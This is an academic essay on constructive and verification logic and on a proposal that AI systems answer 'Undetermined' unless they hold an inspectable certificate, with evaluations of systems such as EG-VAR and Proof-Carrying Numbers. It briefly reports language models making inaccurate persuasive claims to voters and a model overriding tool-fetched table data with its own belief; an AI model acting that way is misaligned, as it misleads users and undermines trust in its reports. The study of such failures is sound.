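Suppose a laboratory test on Monday gives good evidence for p, that a sample contains lead. On Tuesday the laboratory discovers q, that its equipment was contaminated, and the evidence for p disappears for good. If we keep Kripke's clauses but allow this cancellation, some basic laws fail:

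- **"If p, then if q then p."** On Monday, p holds. But "if q then p" does not, because on Tuesday q holds without p.
- **"If p, then not not p."** From Tuesday on, p never holds again, so "not p" holds on Tuesday. Therefore "not not p" fails on Monday, although p holds.

Both are laws of constructive and classical logic alike, so excluded middle is not the cause of the trouble. The first failure also matches common sense. A chemist who trusts Monday's result should not conclude that if the equipment was contaminated, the sample contains lead. The step from p and "if p then r" to r is still valid within any one state. But if p is later cancelled, a system that inferred r from it may have to withdraw r too, so it needs to track which conclusions depend on which evidence.

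One way to restore the usual logic is to build the evidence into the claim. "Monday's results support the presence of lead" remains true on Tuesday. A standard can also declare in advance which public record counts as the evidence. But the claim is then about the record rather than the sample, and a patient wants to know about the lead. Wright (2010) observes in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content* that whether someone may assert a claim depends on that person's information, but the claim's content usually does not.

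The alternative is to let p hold only at states where its warrant will survive at every later state, which is a simple model of superassertibility. Such claims persist by definition, so all the laws of constructive logic hold again. But the chemist cannot apply this rule on Monday, because a result that will survive looks the same then as one that won't.

### A logic of verification

Artemov and Protopopescu keep the BHK account of proof and add a weaker notion beside it. They write K*A* for "A is verified", where a verification is evidence that is conclusive enough for practical purposes. In the main reading, it is evidence that A has a proof, which the verifier may never see. Type theorists have a similar device, a type that records only that another type has a member and hides which one, much as Lean's "there exists" hides its number. Their logic adds three principles to constructive logic:

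1. If A, then K*A*. Anyone with a proof can check it, and a checked proof is a verification.
2. If K*A*, then not not A. Nobody can refute what has been verified.
3. If K(if A then B) and K*A*, then K*B*. Verification carries over to what follows.

The logic does not include "if K*A*, then A", because a verification need not provide a proof. For example, most mathematicians know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true but could not produce a proof. Similarly, in a cryptographic procedure called a zero-knowledge protocol, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the proof or anything else. The second party then has K*A* but no way to get from that to a proof of A.

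This logic accommodates the claims that failed the BHK clauses. Hardy verified "Kismet or Kiss me" without verifying either half, which the logic allows because K(A or B) does not imply "KA or KB". The passenger likewise verified that somebody stole the wallet without identifying the thief. Verification still requires more than irrefutability. Constructive logic proves "not not (p or not p)" for every p, but it does not follow that "p or not p" has been verified.

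The principles also imply that "A cannot be verified" is equivalent to "not A":

1. Suppose that K*A* leads to a contradiction.
2. A proof of A would give K*A* by the first principle, so it would lead to the same contradiction. Therefore "not A" holds.
3. For the other direction, suppose that "not A" holds, and assume K*A*.
4. By the second principle, "not not A" follows, which contradicts "not A". So K*A* leads to a contradiction.

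Percival objected to this result because it seems to confuse falsehood with ignorance. Artemov and Protopopescu answer that "not K*A*" means that assuming a verification of A leads to a contradiction, not just that nobody happens to have verified A. Someone who is merely ignorant cannot show such a contradiction. The answer works for mathematics, but it means the theorem can mislead anyone who reads it as ordinary English. An AI system's report that it could not verify a claim gives no grounds for calling the claim false.

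### Trusted testimony and instruments

Artemov and Protopopescu intend their logic to apply outside mathematics. They point out that the BHK clauses don't refer to numbers, and that courts also speak of proof and conclusive evidence. The logic fits testimony about proofs well. If a reliable expert reports that a theorem *A* has a proof, the listener has K*A* and can reason from it without claiming to have the proof.

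The logic of knowledge fits instruments less well, because of the second principle. A trustworthy thermometer or witness can sometimes wrongly report a claim A, in which case "not not A" is false. Artemov and Protopopescu would say that people who relied on the faulty report believed A but did not know it. Their weaker logic for belief drops the second principle, and they use it to model the Europeans who thought all swans were white. But people cannot tell from a thermometer reading which of the two logics describes them.

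Negative findings show the difficulty more clearly. From K(not A), the second principle gives "not not not A", which is equivalent to "not A". A laboratory report that a sample contains no lead would therefore fully refute the claim that it does, and no later test could overturn that result. A positive report from the same laboratory would yield only "not not A". Real tests do not have this asymmetry, and missing a trace of lead is an ordinary mistake. The logic also assumes that verifications are permanent, which does not fit Monday's cancelled result. The third principle lets a system combine any number of verified claims into one, so small risks of error can add up, as in the lottery paradox.

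A theory of how errors get corrected is more useful here. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two ways of producing the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A calibrated test may have produced the figure, with logs, reference standards and later checks that could expose a mistake. Or a language model working from text alone may have produced it because such figures are common in similar reports. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both. But in the first case, a discrepancy between the sentence and the sample can affect what the system says, so Reynolds calls the sentence "answerable" to the sample.

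The logs and the reading can serve as a certificate for the claim about lead, and software can attach them to an AI system's answer as data from a named tool. Another person can then check that the figure came from the instrument and that the instrument's calibration was up to date. This check is weaker than multiplying 7 by 13, which proves that 91 is composite, because the logs may be in order even if somebody put the wrong sample in the machine.

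## How would a rule of "no certificate, no verdict" work?

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a rule called the Brouwerian assertibility constraint. It covers AI systems in high-stakes domains, where outputs can affect public debate, legal status, health, liberty or similar basic interests. In those domains, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

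The reason for the rule is political. Citizens learn to form and defend judgements by doing it, and a chatbot that supplies fluent verdicts gives them less practice. Jülich concludes that confident verdicts can damage democratic debate even when the system is well calibrated. Lin and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments are cited in support, found that short conversations with language models shifted voters' preferences more than traditional campaign advertising does, and that the models often made inaccurate claims. This shows that the models can persuade, but not how much harm accurate, well-calibrated verdicts would do.

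### Three statuses

The three possible answers describe what the public record supports on a given date. A claim is "Asserted" if the record justifies asserting it, "Denied" if the record justifies denying it, and "Undetermined" if the record justifies neither or seems to justify both. A true claim can therefore be Undetermined, and a false one can be Asserted if the record supports it.

Whoever deploys the system declares the terms in advance, in what Jülich calls a deployment contract. The contract fixes which questions the system covers, which computational checks count, how much computing it may use, what evidential standard applies, any numerical thresholds, and the date of the record. An answer of "Undetermined" must also come with at least one of five reason codes:

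- **U-EVIDENCE.** The public record lacks sufficient grounds for either verdict.
- **U-ADEQUACY.** A certificate fails some requirement of the contract, for instance because its source has no standing. The code also applies when nobody has an acceptable way to break the claim into checkable parts.
- **U-MODEL.** The certified bounds on a number do not settle the comparison the claim depends on.
- **U-COMPUTE.** The system used up its permitted resources before finding a certificate.
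- **U-CONFLICT.** There is an adequate certificate for each side.

None of the codes means that the question is undecidable, and the same caution applies to Brouwer's four cases. A user can learn from the codes what could change the answer, such as a missing contract or more computing time. Jülich compares this to Regulation B, the American credit rule that requires lenders to give specific reasons for turning somebody down, or to provide them on request.

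### Sound computations and public standing

A certificate has fields for its type, claim, witness, assumptions, scope and provenance. It has two time stamps, one for the computation and one for the public record, because it combines two kinds of support.

One kind of certificate shows that a computation was sound. Suppose a program estimates the value of a gift and returns an interval that must contain the value if certain appraisal assumptions hold. A citizen who doubts the interval can ask an auditor to run the check again. The other kind shows that a public record supports the claim. Its validity depends on whether the cited documents are authentic and whether their source counts under the declared standard. Recomputing can't settle these questions, so a citizen who doubts this kind of certificate has to turn to the procedures that give the source its standing.

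The two kinds of support also behave differently over time. While the record stays the same, further computation can only narrow the interval, so a settled comparison stays settled, as claims do in Kripke's models. Public standing, however, can lapse when a rebuttal enters the record, as when the contamination cancelled Monday's laboratory result. The certificate is dated because a claim about the record on a given date stays true even if a rebuttal is added later.

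Jülich sets three tests for a certificate. It must be checkable, so that an auditor can verify its fields. It must be adequate, which includes applying to the case at hand and being open to challenge. An authentic committee report about a different lease by the same official would be checkable but not adequate. The certificate must also be forcing, meaning that its witness settles the question. A report on the right lease would not be forcing on the charge of bribery if it listed payments but not their purpose.

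An authentic report may still not support the claim that a language model draws from it. The contract therefore has to provide a check independent of the model that read the report, either a finding in a structured format or a documented review by an accountable person. It must also prevent selective disclosure. If the standard requires a search for contrary evidence, the certificate has to include a record of that search, and the verdict's reliability is limited by what the search covered.

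### The secretary and the oil leases

Jülich's fictional example is loosely based on Teapot Dome, an American bribery scandal of the 1920s. A cabinet secretary named Brat Fable has leased federal oil reserves on very favourable terms, and there are rumours of loans and gifts from company executives. A citizen asks a chatbot, Tooth Social, whether the secretary behaved corruptly. The declared standard breaks "serious corruption" into six parts, all of which must hold for the same official, the same official act and the same benefit.

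| Part of the charge | At first | After a congressional report |
|---|---|---|
| He held the office | established | established |
| He awarded the leases | established | established |
| He received the transfer | open: incomplete documents | established from subpoenaed records |
| The transfer was worth at least $500,000 | open: $300,000 to $800,000 | established: $760,000 to $840,000 |
| The lease terms were below market | open: no sufficient valuation | established from new valuation evidence |
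| The transfer was in exchange for the leases | open: no eligible finding | established by the committee's finding |
| **Status** | **Undetermined** | **Asserted** |

In the fourth row, the system may assert that the transfer reached the threshold if the lower end of the interval is at least $500,000, and may deny it if the upper end is below $500,000. The first interval extends on both sides of the threshold, so the system may do neither. A system that relied on a single best estimate would have answered yes, because the midpoint is $550,000. The second interval lies wholly above the threshold, but that alone would not have been enough to establish the charge, which also needs the other five parts. The most important of these is the committee's finding of an exchange.

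The upper end of the estimate rose from $800,000 to $840,000. If the true value is $830,000, the system had certified a first interval that did not contain it. Jülich explains that each interval is sound relative to the record at its own date, and that the subpoenaed documents prompted a new valuation, not a refinement of the old one. "Certified" therefore means certified given the documents available at the time. A reader could easily take it to mean more, particularly if the system denied that the payment was large because partial records put the upper end below the threshold. So Jülich requires any denial based on such a bound to account for evidence that may be missing.

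After the chatbot makes its assertion, the citizen replies that the committee's finding is convincing but asks who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. The contract specifies that figure, so the citizen can question it directly, and can challenge the list of parts in the same way. On the central matter, though, the chatbot has only reported the judgement of a body with standing, without adding its own.

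### Denying that any bribe took place

The charge is that *some* official act and *some* benefit were related in the required way. The system may assert this only if it can identify one such act and one such benefit, with evidence for each part of the charge. It may deny the charge only if it can rule out that relation for every act and every benefit within the declared scope.

Suppose that journalists have reported three transfers and investigators show that all three were innocent. There may be a fourth that nobody has reported, so the investigators have refuted three allegations but not the general charge. A court finding that the transfers had nothing to do with the leases would refute the charge only if it ruled out every way of establishing it that the standard accepts. A present lack of evidence, as in De's empirical negation, is not a refutation. An ordinary classifier does not distinguish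 the two when it outputs "no" because an overall corruption score is low.

An innocent secretary could therefore remain Undetermined indefinitely, and readers may take a persistent "Undetermined" as a hint of guilt. Jülich proposes that contracts about named people should also include specified allegations, each naming a particular act and a particular transfer. Showing that the secretary never received the transfer would defeat the allegation. This helps when an accuser has named a transfer, but if there is only a vague rumour, the system can only explain why it cannot clear him. Denials would also have to distinguish acquittal, insufficient evidence and factual innocence.

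### The design lemma

Some companies will want a system that never answers "Undetermined". Jülich's design lemma describes what such a system must be able to do, given a fixed contract and a question p(*x*) that applies to every case *x* within its scope.

- An interface is *binary-total* if, for every *x* in the scope, it finishes within its permitted resources and answers yes or no.
- It is *certificate-sound* if every yes comes with an adequate certificate that establishes p(*x*), and every no comes with an adequate certificate that establishes "not p(*x*)".
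- A *witnessed decision procedure* is a procedure that, for every *x* in the scope, stops within those resources and returns one of the two sides with an adequate certificate for it.

**Lemma.** Any interface that is binary-total and certificate-sound yields a witnessed decision procedure for p on its scope.

The proof assumes that the interface keeps a finite record of each run, called a trace, and that a program can check each certificate in the trace within the permitted resources.

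1. Take any *x* in the scope and run the interface. Because it is binary-total, it stops and answers yes or no.
2. Because it is certificate-sound, the trace contains an adequate certificate for that answer.
3. The trace is finite and a program can check each certificate, so a program can go through the trace and select the first certificate that establishes the answer.
4. Return the answer with that certificate. This works for every *x*, so running the interface and then searching its trace is a witnessed decision procedure.

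So where no decision procedure exists, no interface can be both binary-total and certificate-sound. For example, suppose p(*x*) is "program *x* halts" and the scope includes every program. Turing proved that no procedure can decide this, so any system that always answers yes or no will give some verdicts without proper certificates. A system that can also answer "Undetermined" may still certify many cases. It can show that a program halts by running it until it stops, or find a proof that a particular program loops forever.

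### How much the lemma shows

The proof is short because the interface is already nearly a decision procedure. The converse is almost immediate, since anyone with a witnessed decision procedure can print its answer, attach its certificate and call the result an interface. The two descriptions therefore cover nearly the same systems, and Jülich acknowledges that the lemma matters less for its proof than for showing which design commitments are incompatible.

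The lemma also applies to fewer questions than the proposal does. It requires that a certificate for "no" refute the claim. Certificates that rest on public standing can fail this condition, because one eligible source may find for the charge and another against it. Jülich therefore does not apply the lemma to the oil leases. "Undetermined" is still the right answer there at first, but it follows directly from the rule against verdicts without certificates. The lemma applies most clearly to formal questions and numerical comparisons.

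Whether a system that compares numbers ever needs to abstain depends largely on the contract. A computer can always tell whether one stored number is larger than another, so a system that only had to compare its own scores would never need to abstain. Abstaining can become necessary when the contract requires a guarantee that the result would survive rounding errors or small changes to the input. It can also become necessary if the scores are real numbers in the constructive sense, known only through ever narrower intervals, because there is no general method for deciding whether two such numbers are equal or which is larger. With several labels, the system may categorically assert that one scores highest only if that label's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others.

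Failing to meet the lemma does not show that a question is undecidable, because the lemma is relative to a budget. A system with one second per question may be unable to certify whether a very large number has a factor ending in 7, although trial division would eventually settle the question.

What remains is useful to buyers and regulators of such systems. If a company promises a certified yes or no on every question in some area, a customer can ask to see the decision procedure, and in many areas nobody has one. The lemma also distinguishes this abstention from the usual kind in machine learning, where developers choose how many questions to leave unanswered to reduce errors. Under Jülich's rule, developers cannot lower the rate of "Undetermined" by accepting a higher risk of error.

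### Four ways out

A developer whose system cannot certify every case has four options.

1. **Issue some verdicts without certificates.** This keeps the yes-or-no format and gives up the rule.
2. **Treat a failure to establish the claim as a denial.** This would turn the secretary's open case into "not corrupt". It is justified only where the record is known to be complete, as with a reliable passenger list.
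3. **Narrow the scope to cases the system can settle.** This respects the rule but changes what the system offers, so the developer has to account for the change publicly.
4. **Keep the scope and answer "Undetermined".** Jülich defends this option and adds a duty to explain to the people affected what keeps the case open.

The third option makes abstention rates hard to interpret. Two versions of Tooth Social could report the same fall in "Undetermined" answers, one because its operators obtained records that settled open cases, and the other because its operators declared every question that needs a congressional finding to be out of scope. Jülich therefore wants outside auditors to control changes to the contract, and wants systems to log out-of-scope questions separately and answer them with a notice instead of a verdict. Without such controls, a company could also weaken its standard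 of evidence and advertise the system as more decisive.

### What Brouwer contributes

Jülich uses intuitionistic logic to help support the rule, and reads a promise of certified verdicts as a commitment to "p or not p" in the BHK sense. But the proof of the lemma also works in classical logic. It deals only with finite traces and checks that always end, and constructivists accept excluded middle for these too. An engineer can believe that every claim is either true or false and still accept all three statuses, since a claim may lack a certificate either way. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997 and Jülich cites as a precedent, required programs to come with a checkable proof of compliance with a safety policy. Engineers can use it whether or not they accept excluded middle.

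Several of the design choices come from the intuitionistic tradition. It explains why denying a "some" claim takes more than a missing witness, and why "not established" and "refuted" need separate labels. It also ties entitlement to assert a claim to a date. The interval rule for thresholds follows Brouwer, who treated a real number as something a person builds up through successive intervals. A designer who started from statistics would probably have chosen differently on the first two points and let a low score count as a denial.

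Putnam's theory of truth shows how easily the labels can be confused. In 1981 he proposed that truth is what people would rationally accept under ideal conditions. Wright objected that if negation behaves classically, a claim that ideal inquirers could not support would have to be false, so there would be no undecidable questions. Jülich sees the label "Undetermined" in an interface as the counterpart of the intuitionist's refusal to accept that conclusion.

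In other respects the proposal departs from Brouwer, whose constructions were private mental acts that stayed valid once carried out. Its certificates are public documents that a later finding can invalidate. Martin-Löf's account, in which an assertion gives the hearer the right to ask for the proof, is arguably a closer precedent.

### Captured committees and disputed thresholds

A certificate that cites a public body is only as trustworthy as that body. If the oil companies' allies or rivals had gained control of the congressional committee, its finding could still meet the declared standard, and the chatbot would repeat it with a certificate attached. The committee could also distort the valuation by releasing only some of the subpoenaed records. Jülich accepts that the system would then "launder compromised evidential authority into contractually licensed assertion".

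The reply is that the certificate makes the dependence visible. The contract has to declare who may ask for a re-examination, what they may challenge and how a successful challenge changes the status. But Jülich concedes that this does not detect capture, and that a challenge requires the same public capacities whose decline prompted the proposal. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, describe public assertions as resting on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust. A certificate can record such a chain, but somebody must still be able and willing to test each link. The rule has a modest advantage over an ordinary chatbot here, because a citizen who is misled can see which committee was responsible.

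A related objection is that no calculation shows that $500,000 is the right line between a minor favour and serious corruption. Jülich has legal, democratic or professional bodies set such figures and requires the contract to publish them. Many political disputes are about these choices, and some have no accepted breakdown into checkable parts. In those cases the rule forbids the system from inventing a breakdown, and the answer is "Undetermined" with the code U-ADEQUACY.

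*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) gives a reason not to let the model decide which sources have standing. The study tested six AI systems on short policy arguments attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK, and 0.639 when the same text was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.742 and 0.721. A constant preference for one organisation would have produced the same gap on both texts, so the effect of the source depended on what the argument said. These were ratings of arguments, not judgements about official findings, but they suggest that a model deciding which sources have standing might apply inconsistent criteria.

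Loi still allows AI systems to consider sources, because when nobody can verify a claim directly, who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it are evidence. Loi proposes an "epistemic constitution", a set of explicit norms, open to challenge, for how systems weigh claims and sources and how they form and express their conclusions. It could work together with Jülich's contract, which governs the verdicts a system may issue, because even a contract that lists eligible sources leaves open how much weight each deserves when they disagree.

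### Claims in free prose

A system must identify the claim it is about to make before it can look for a certificate. In the oil-lease case the questions are already specified, but chatbots write paragraphs, and a single sentence may contain several claims or only imply one. Jülich's framework requires a checkable mapping from each utterance to a claim, which Jülich calls claim routing, and returns "Undetermined" when the mapping fails. Jülich does not solve the problem of identifying the claims. In the near term, developers can avoid it by restricting outputs to templates or forms whose claims are fixed in advance.

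That restriction removes much of what makes a chatbot useful. It also leaves a gap, since a system can influence people without making a categorical claim. The sentence "The secretary's bank balance grew remarkably that year" may be true, certified and damaging. The rule covers such an insinuation only if claim routing detects the accusation in it. The rule does not cover the order in which a system presents facts, the facts it leaves out or its tone, and Jülich leaves these to other measures such as privacy, competition and education. A system that abstains by answering "Undetermined" can also steer the reader through the descriptive details it chooses to add, even if each has its own certificate.

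### The social costs of abstention

Declining to give a verdict also has consequences. Suppose a benefits office must decide a claim by a legal deadline and its AI system answers "Undetermined". The claimant needs the money for rent, so a long delay can be as bad for them as a refusal. Jülich replies that the status of the evidence does not determine what the office should do. The office needs a separate policy for such cases, which might be to pass them to a person, follow a legal presumption or pay as a precaution. Criminal courts already have such a policy in the presumption of innocence, which governs how they treat a defendant whose guilt nobody has established.

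The reply is sound, but it leaves the hard decision, what to do with an Undetermined claim, outside the framework. An office that automatically refuses every such claim would follow the rule for assertions but still treat missing evidence as a no. The default matters more to the claimant than the label, so Jülich asks institutions to specify in advance what an "Undetermined" answer triggers.

These burdens would probably not fall equally. A person with a long employment history and complete records is easier to certify than one who has worked informally or moved between countries. Groups that official data cover poorly or measure badly may therefore get more "Undetermined" answers, and so face more delay and scrutiny. Jülich recommends tracking the rate of these answers for each group and guaranteeing quick routes to review. Tracking would reveal a disparity but not remove its cause, which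 is often the records themselves. The rule can therefore penalise people whom institutions have failed to document, even if it treats every certificate alike.

### Wu, Saxena and the missing speaker

Wu's *From capability to assertability* (2026) is about regulating how people and systems present claims produced with the help of language models. Its title reflects the same shift as Jülich's proposal, from what a model can do to what anyone may assert based on it. Jülich cites Wu on two of the limits above: abstention can burden some groups more than others, and a rule about presenting claims cannot make the standards behind it legitimate.

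Saxena's *Assertion without a speaker* (2026) approaches language models through testimony and tracking. In epistemology, a belief tracks a fact if it would have been different had the fact been different. Either tracking or certification can occur without the other. A system might track the truth about oil leases very well without giving a citizen anything to inspect, and a captured committee could supply a certificate in perfect order for a false charge. A standard could therefore do without certificates if it aimed only at reliable output, but it would need them to let citizens argue back.

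The lack of a speaker matters because people usually trust testimony partly on the grounds that the speaker takes responsibility for it. Reynolds argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a witness. A certificate would not give the model that standing, nor would it meet Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that an asserter be open to sanctions. It would still let challengers have the status revised, even if there is nobody to reproach.

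Other writers keep a person in that role. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) separates three steps that Jülich's interface combines: completing the verification of a claim, judging how well the evidence supports it, and deciding to present it as warranted. Completed verification may show that a claim lacks support, or produce mixed evidence that a researcher can report with its limitations. A positive result does not oblige anyone to publish, and an identifiable person takes responsibility for whatever is published. This works better for a research group, which can spend days on a claim, than for a public chatbot that answers millions of questions.

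*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) places responsibility in the practice surrounding a model. In its example, a clinician can use the same model as a general-purpose chatbot or inside a clinical workflow that preserves the documents behind each claim, lets colleagues contest it and assigns responsibility at identifiable points. The clinician has much better grounds for relying on the model within that workflow. Jülich's contract mostly requires workflow features like these, so a hospital could adopt large parts of it without changing its model.

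## What have systems built on these ideas achieved?

Jülich's rule is a proposal, but researchers have built systems that withhold a verdict, or at least a mark of approval, when a check fails. One system requires a Lean proof for the whole answer, while others check single numbers, whether the evidence is complete, or whether it contradicts the answer. In every case, the results depend heavily on an unproved step between the user's question and the check.

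### EG-VAR: proofs that rest on fetched data

EG-VAR is a system for answering questions about data tables. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, designed it to call an answer "verified" only if Lean accepts a proof that rests on data a tool fetched. Without such a proof, the system abstains. It has four layers:

- **Tools.** Ordinary programs look up cells, filter rows, and compute totals or maxima. Each result comes with a record of the query and the source.
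- **Source descriptions.** Each table has a list of rules, called lifts, that lead from facts about its cells to facts about the world.
- **The Lean kernel.** It checks every proof.
- **The language model.** It requests tool operations, chooses an answer and writes the proof. The guarantee does not depend on the model being right.

A tool's result enters the proof as an axiom. To stop the model from adding its own axioms, EG-VAR lets only the runtime that operates the tools add them, and only after a tool has returned a result. The model fills in the body of a proof and cannot change the rest of the file.

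The central rule, `mkVerified`, creates verified evidence for a claim only if a tool returned a particular result for a particular query and the claim is one that a fixed function assigns to that result. Ren calls this the only rule that creates verified evidence, but the program that audits finished proofs also accepts a proof that combines a lift with an observation the runtime recorded.

"Verified" is the highest of four grades of evidence, above "supported", "plausible" and "speculative". A proof may lower the grade of a piece of evidence, for instance because the data are out of date, but no rule can raise it. A conclusion therefore never has a higher grade than its weakest premise, so a guess by the model can't become a verified fact after a few steps of reasoning. However, the grades don't reflect how uncertainty accumulates across premises. A conclusion drawn from ten plausible premises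 is still graded plausible, even if it is unlikely that all ten are true.

### From a question to a verified answer

One of Ren's examples asks which crater in a table has the largest diameter. In slightly simplified notation, the goal is:

```
Σ (e : String) (v : Value), Evidence Verified (ArgmaxWhere "diameter (km)" all e v)
```

To meet this goal, the model must supply a name *e*, a value *v*, and verified evidence that *e* has the largest diameter of all the craters in the table and that this diameter is *v*. The system gets there in five steps:

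1. The model asks for the row with the largest number in the diameter column, together with that row's entry in the "name" column.
2. The runtime carries out the operation, which returns "cleopatra" and 78.
3. The runtime records two facts about the table. A certain row contains the maximum, 78, and the same row has "cleopatra" in its "name" column.
4. A lift combines these facts into verified evidence that Cleopatra has the largest diameter. This step assumes that the "name" column identifies the crater in each row.
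5. The model writes a proof that uses "cleopatra" as the name. Lean accepts the proof, and the system returns the name as its answer.

If the model had written a different name, its evidence would not have matched the goal, and Lean would have rejected the proof. The system can extract the answer because the goal is a pair containing a value and evidence for it. Lean's "there exists" would have hidden the value from programs. The format follows the BHK clause for "some", but EG-VAR does not ban excluded middle, because it permits Lean's three standard axioms.

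Some questions require several pieces of evidence. One asks how many more executions, in person and in effigy, the Spanish Inquisition carried out in Córdoba than in Valencia. Four tool operations return 17 and 19 for Córdoba and 2 and 0 for Valencia. The proof must include evidence for each number and show that (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34. Only 15 of the 120 questions in Ren's main test combined evidence in this way.

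The system also abstains when a table lacks the lift a claim needs. In one case Ren describes, Lean rejected every attempted proof for this reason. Without the checker, the same model with the same tools used a related operation instead, and its answer happened to be right.

### Who writes the goal

Ren's main test used 120 questions from TableBench, a public collection of questions about tables. A pipeline of language models selected questions it classified as unambiguous and wrote the goals and lifts in advance. Claude Sonnet drafted them, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked for systematic problems but did not edit individual entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the questions in four setups.

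| Setup | Right answers (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Table only, no tools | 107 |
| All tools | 113 |
| Tools selected for each table | 114 |
| EG-VAR with the same selected tools and a pre-written goal | 120 |

The six extra right answers came from both the pre-written goals and proof checking. One question asked which "time" had the lowest local magnitude. The goal specified that "time" meant the date, but Sonnet without the checker gave a time of day, 08:36. On the other five, Sonnet without the checker made mistakes such as dropping a filter or averaging the wrong rows. The goals prevented these mistakes by spelling out the calculation, since Lean would not accept a proof of anything else.

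In a second test on the same questions, the model also had to write the goal. The lifts were still ready-made.

| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 (84.2%) | 105 (87.5%) |
| Different answer under another defensible reading | 5 (4.2%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| Different answer because of a fault in the benchmark | 2 (1.7%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| Wrong answer because the goal misstated the question | 4 (3.3%) | 2 (1.7%) |
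| Abstained after Lean rejected the proof | 3 (2.5%) | 6 (5.0%) |
| Gave up before reaching a proof | 5 (4.2%) | 0 |

Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had misstated the goal or given up. The Opus column is therefore based on the assumption that Opus would have matched Sonnet on the other 111.

With EG-VAR, Sonnet gave 101 correct answers, fewer than the 107 it gave with only the table. Abstention explains only part of the difference. The system gave verdicts on 112 questions (93 percent), and 90 percent of those verdicts matched the expected answer. Sonnet with the selected tools and no checker answered every question and was right on 95 percent. Counting only the four misstated goals as errors makes EG-VAR look much better, but an equally lenient count would also excuse the answer "08:36". On this evidence, the checker makes answers easier to audit but not more accurate.

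For example, one question was about the difference in total goals between a league's top-scoring forward and its top-scoring midfielder. Sonnet without the checker answered 6, while EG-VAR with the pre-written proof goal gave the correct answer, 7. When Sonnet wrote the proof goal itself, it used the column for league goals instead of the one for total goals, and the system returned 6 again, now with a valid proof. In another case, Sonnet's notes limited a list of mountain peaks to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but its proof goal left out the country. A simple program could catch this second kind of mistake by comparing the model's notes with its proof goal, as Ren suggests.

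### Altered tables

Language models sometimes ignore a source that conflicts with what they learned in training. To test this, Ren changed entries in real tables and asked questions whose answers depended on the changes. One panel of 20 questions used extreme changes, such as giving Egypt a population of 12. A second panel used changes of 10 to 25 percent, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa. The goals were again written in advance. The table shows how many answers matched the altered data.

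| Setup | Sonnet, extreme | Sonnet, subtle | Haiku, extreme | Haiku, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Selected tools | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Sonnet with tools but no checker followed the table in 80 percent of the extreme cases and 90 percent of the subtle ones. In one case, it looked up populations of 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, but answered that Egypt's was larger. It gave the same answer when the question began with "According to the table below". Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, followed the tools every time, so the checker did not improve its score.

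Before the extreme panel, Ren predicted that Sonnet with tools would override the data in at least three of the five subject areas, but it did so only for country populations. In the subtle panel, which Ren designed next, Sonnet with tools failed only on two comparisons, Egypt with Yemen and Madrid with Berlin.

These scores measure faithfulness to a source, not truth. Egypt has more people than Yemen, so Sonnet's answer was true and EG-VAR's verified answer was false. A careful analyst would report the figure of 12 and add that it must be a mistake. EG-VAR's proof can't include that caveat, because the runtime has already entered the figure as an axiom.

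### What EG-VAR leaves to trust

Ren proves that if a file passes the audit, every verified answer in it depends on a recorded tool result, and Lean has checked every step of the deduction. An outside auditor can repeat the check without running a language model. The auditor needs the Lean file, the log of tool results, and the exact versions of EG-VAR's definitions and the lifts. The definitions are about 1,000 lines of Lean.

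The proof does not guarantee that the goal matches the question, that the source is right, or that the runtime is free of bugs. A lift may also misinterpret the table, and Lean will then certify a false claim without warning. The table of country populations alone has 63 lifts. An expert would have to check each one only once, since later questions about the table can reuse it, but in these experiments language models did most of that checking too.

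In Jülich's terms, EG-VAR certifies that a computation was sound but leaves someone else to judge the standing of the source. By abstaining, it avoids the conflict that the design lemma describes.

### Checking every number on the screen

A much lighter check covers only the numbers in an answer. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) presents such a check, developed at the World Bank for chatbots that draw on official statistics. A database returns each figure with an identifier, and the model has to put a tag containing that identifier around the number in its answer. Before showing the answer, the display program looks up the identifier and compares the two values. It marks a matching number "verified", adds a warning to one that doesn't match, and leaves an untagged number unmarked. The model can't fake the mark by printing a tick, because the display program works out the status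 itself.

A declared policy sets what counts as a match. It may require exact equality or allow rounding, units such as thousands, or a margin of error after words like "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, a user asks about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, the database returns 5.69201612823412 percent, and the model writes 5.69. Under the exact policy, the program flags this answer, though it is reasonable. A policy that allowed rounding to two decimal places would accept it, and one that allowed rounding to whole numbers would also accept 6. A stricter policy can remove marks that indicate a match but never add any.

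Solatorio proves that no number gets the mark without a matching record and that every failure leaves the number unmarked. Both results follow almost directly from how the program works, and they cover very little of the sentence containing the number. In the demonstration, the model wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69 percent. The record did not describe the figure as a projection, but the check would have accepted the number anyway. The check also does not cover ratios, sums or other values that the model calculates. Solatorio did not measure how often models tag their numbers correctly, so the protocol's practical coverage is unknown.

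Unlike Jülich's rule, the protocol lets unsupported claims through and relies on readers to notice a missing mark. That keeps the chatbot useful, but readers may take a mark on one number as approval of the whole answer.

### Deciding whether the evidence is complete

Many questions need several facts. To say which of two films came out first, a system needs both release dates, but a search may return plenty of text about both films and only one of the dates. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang, 2026) presents Certify, a system that works out in advance which facts a question requires.

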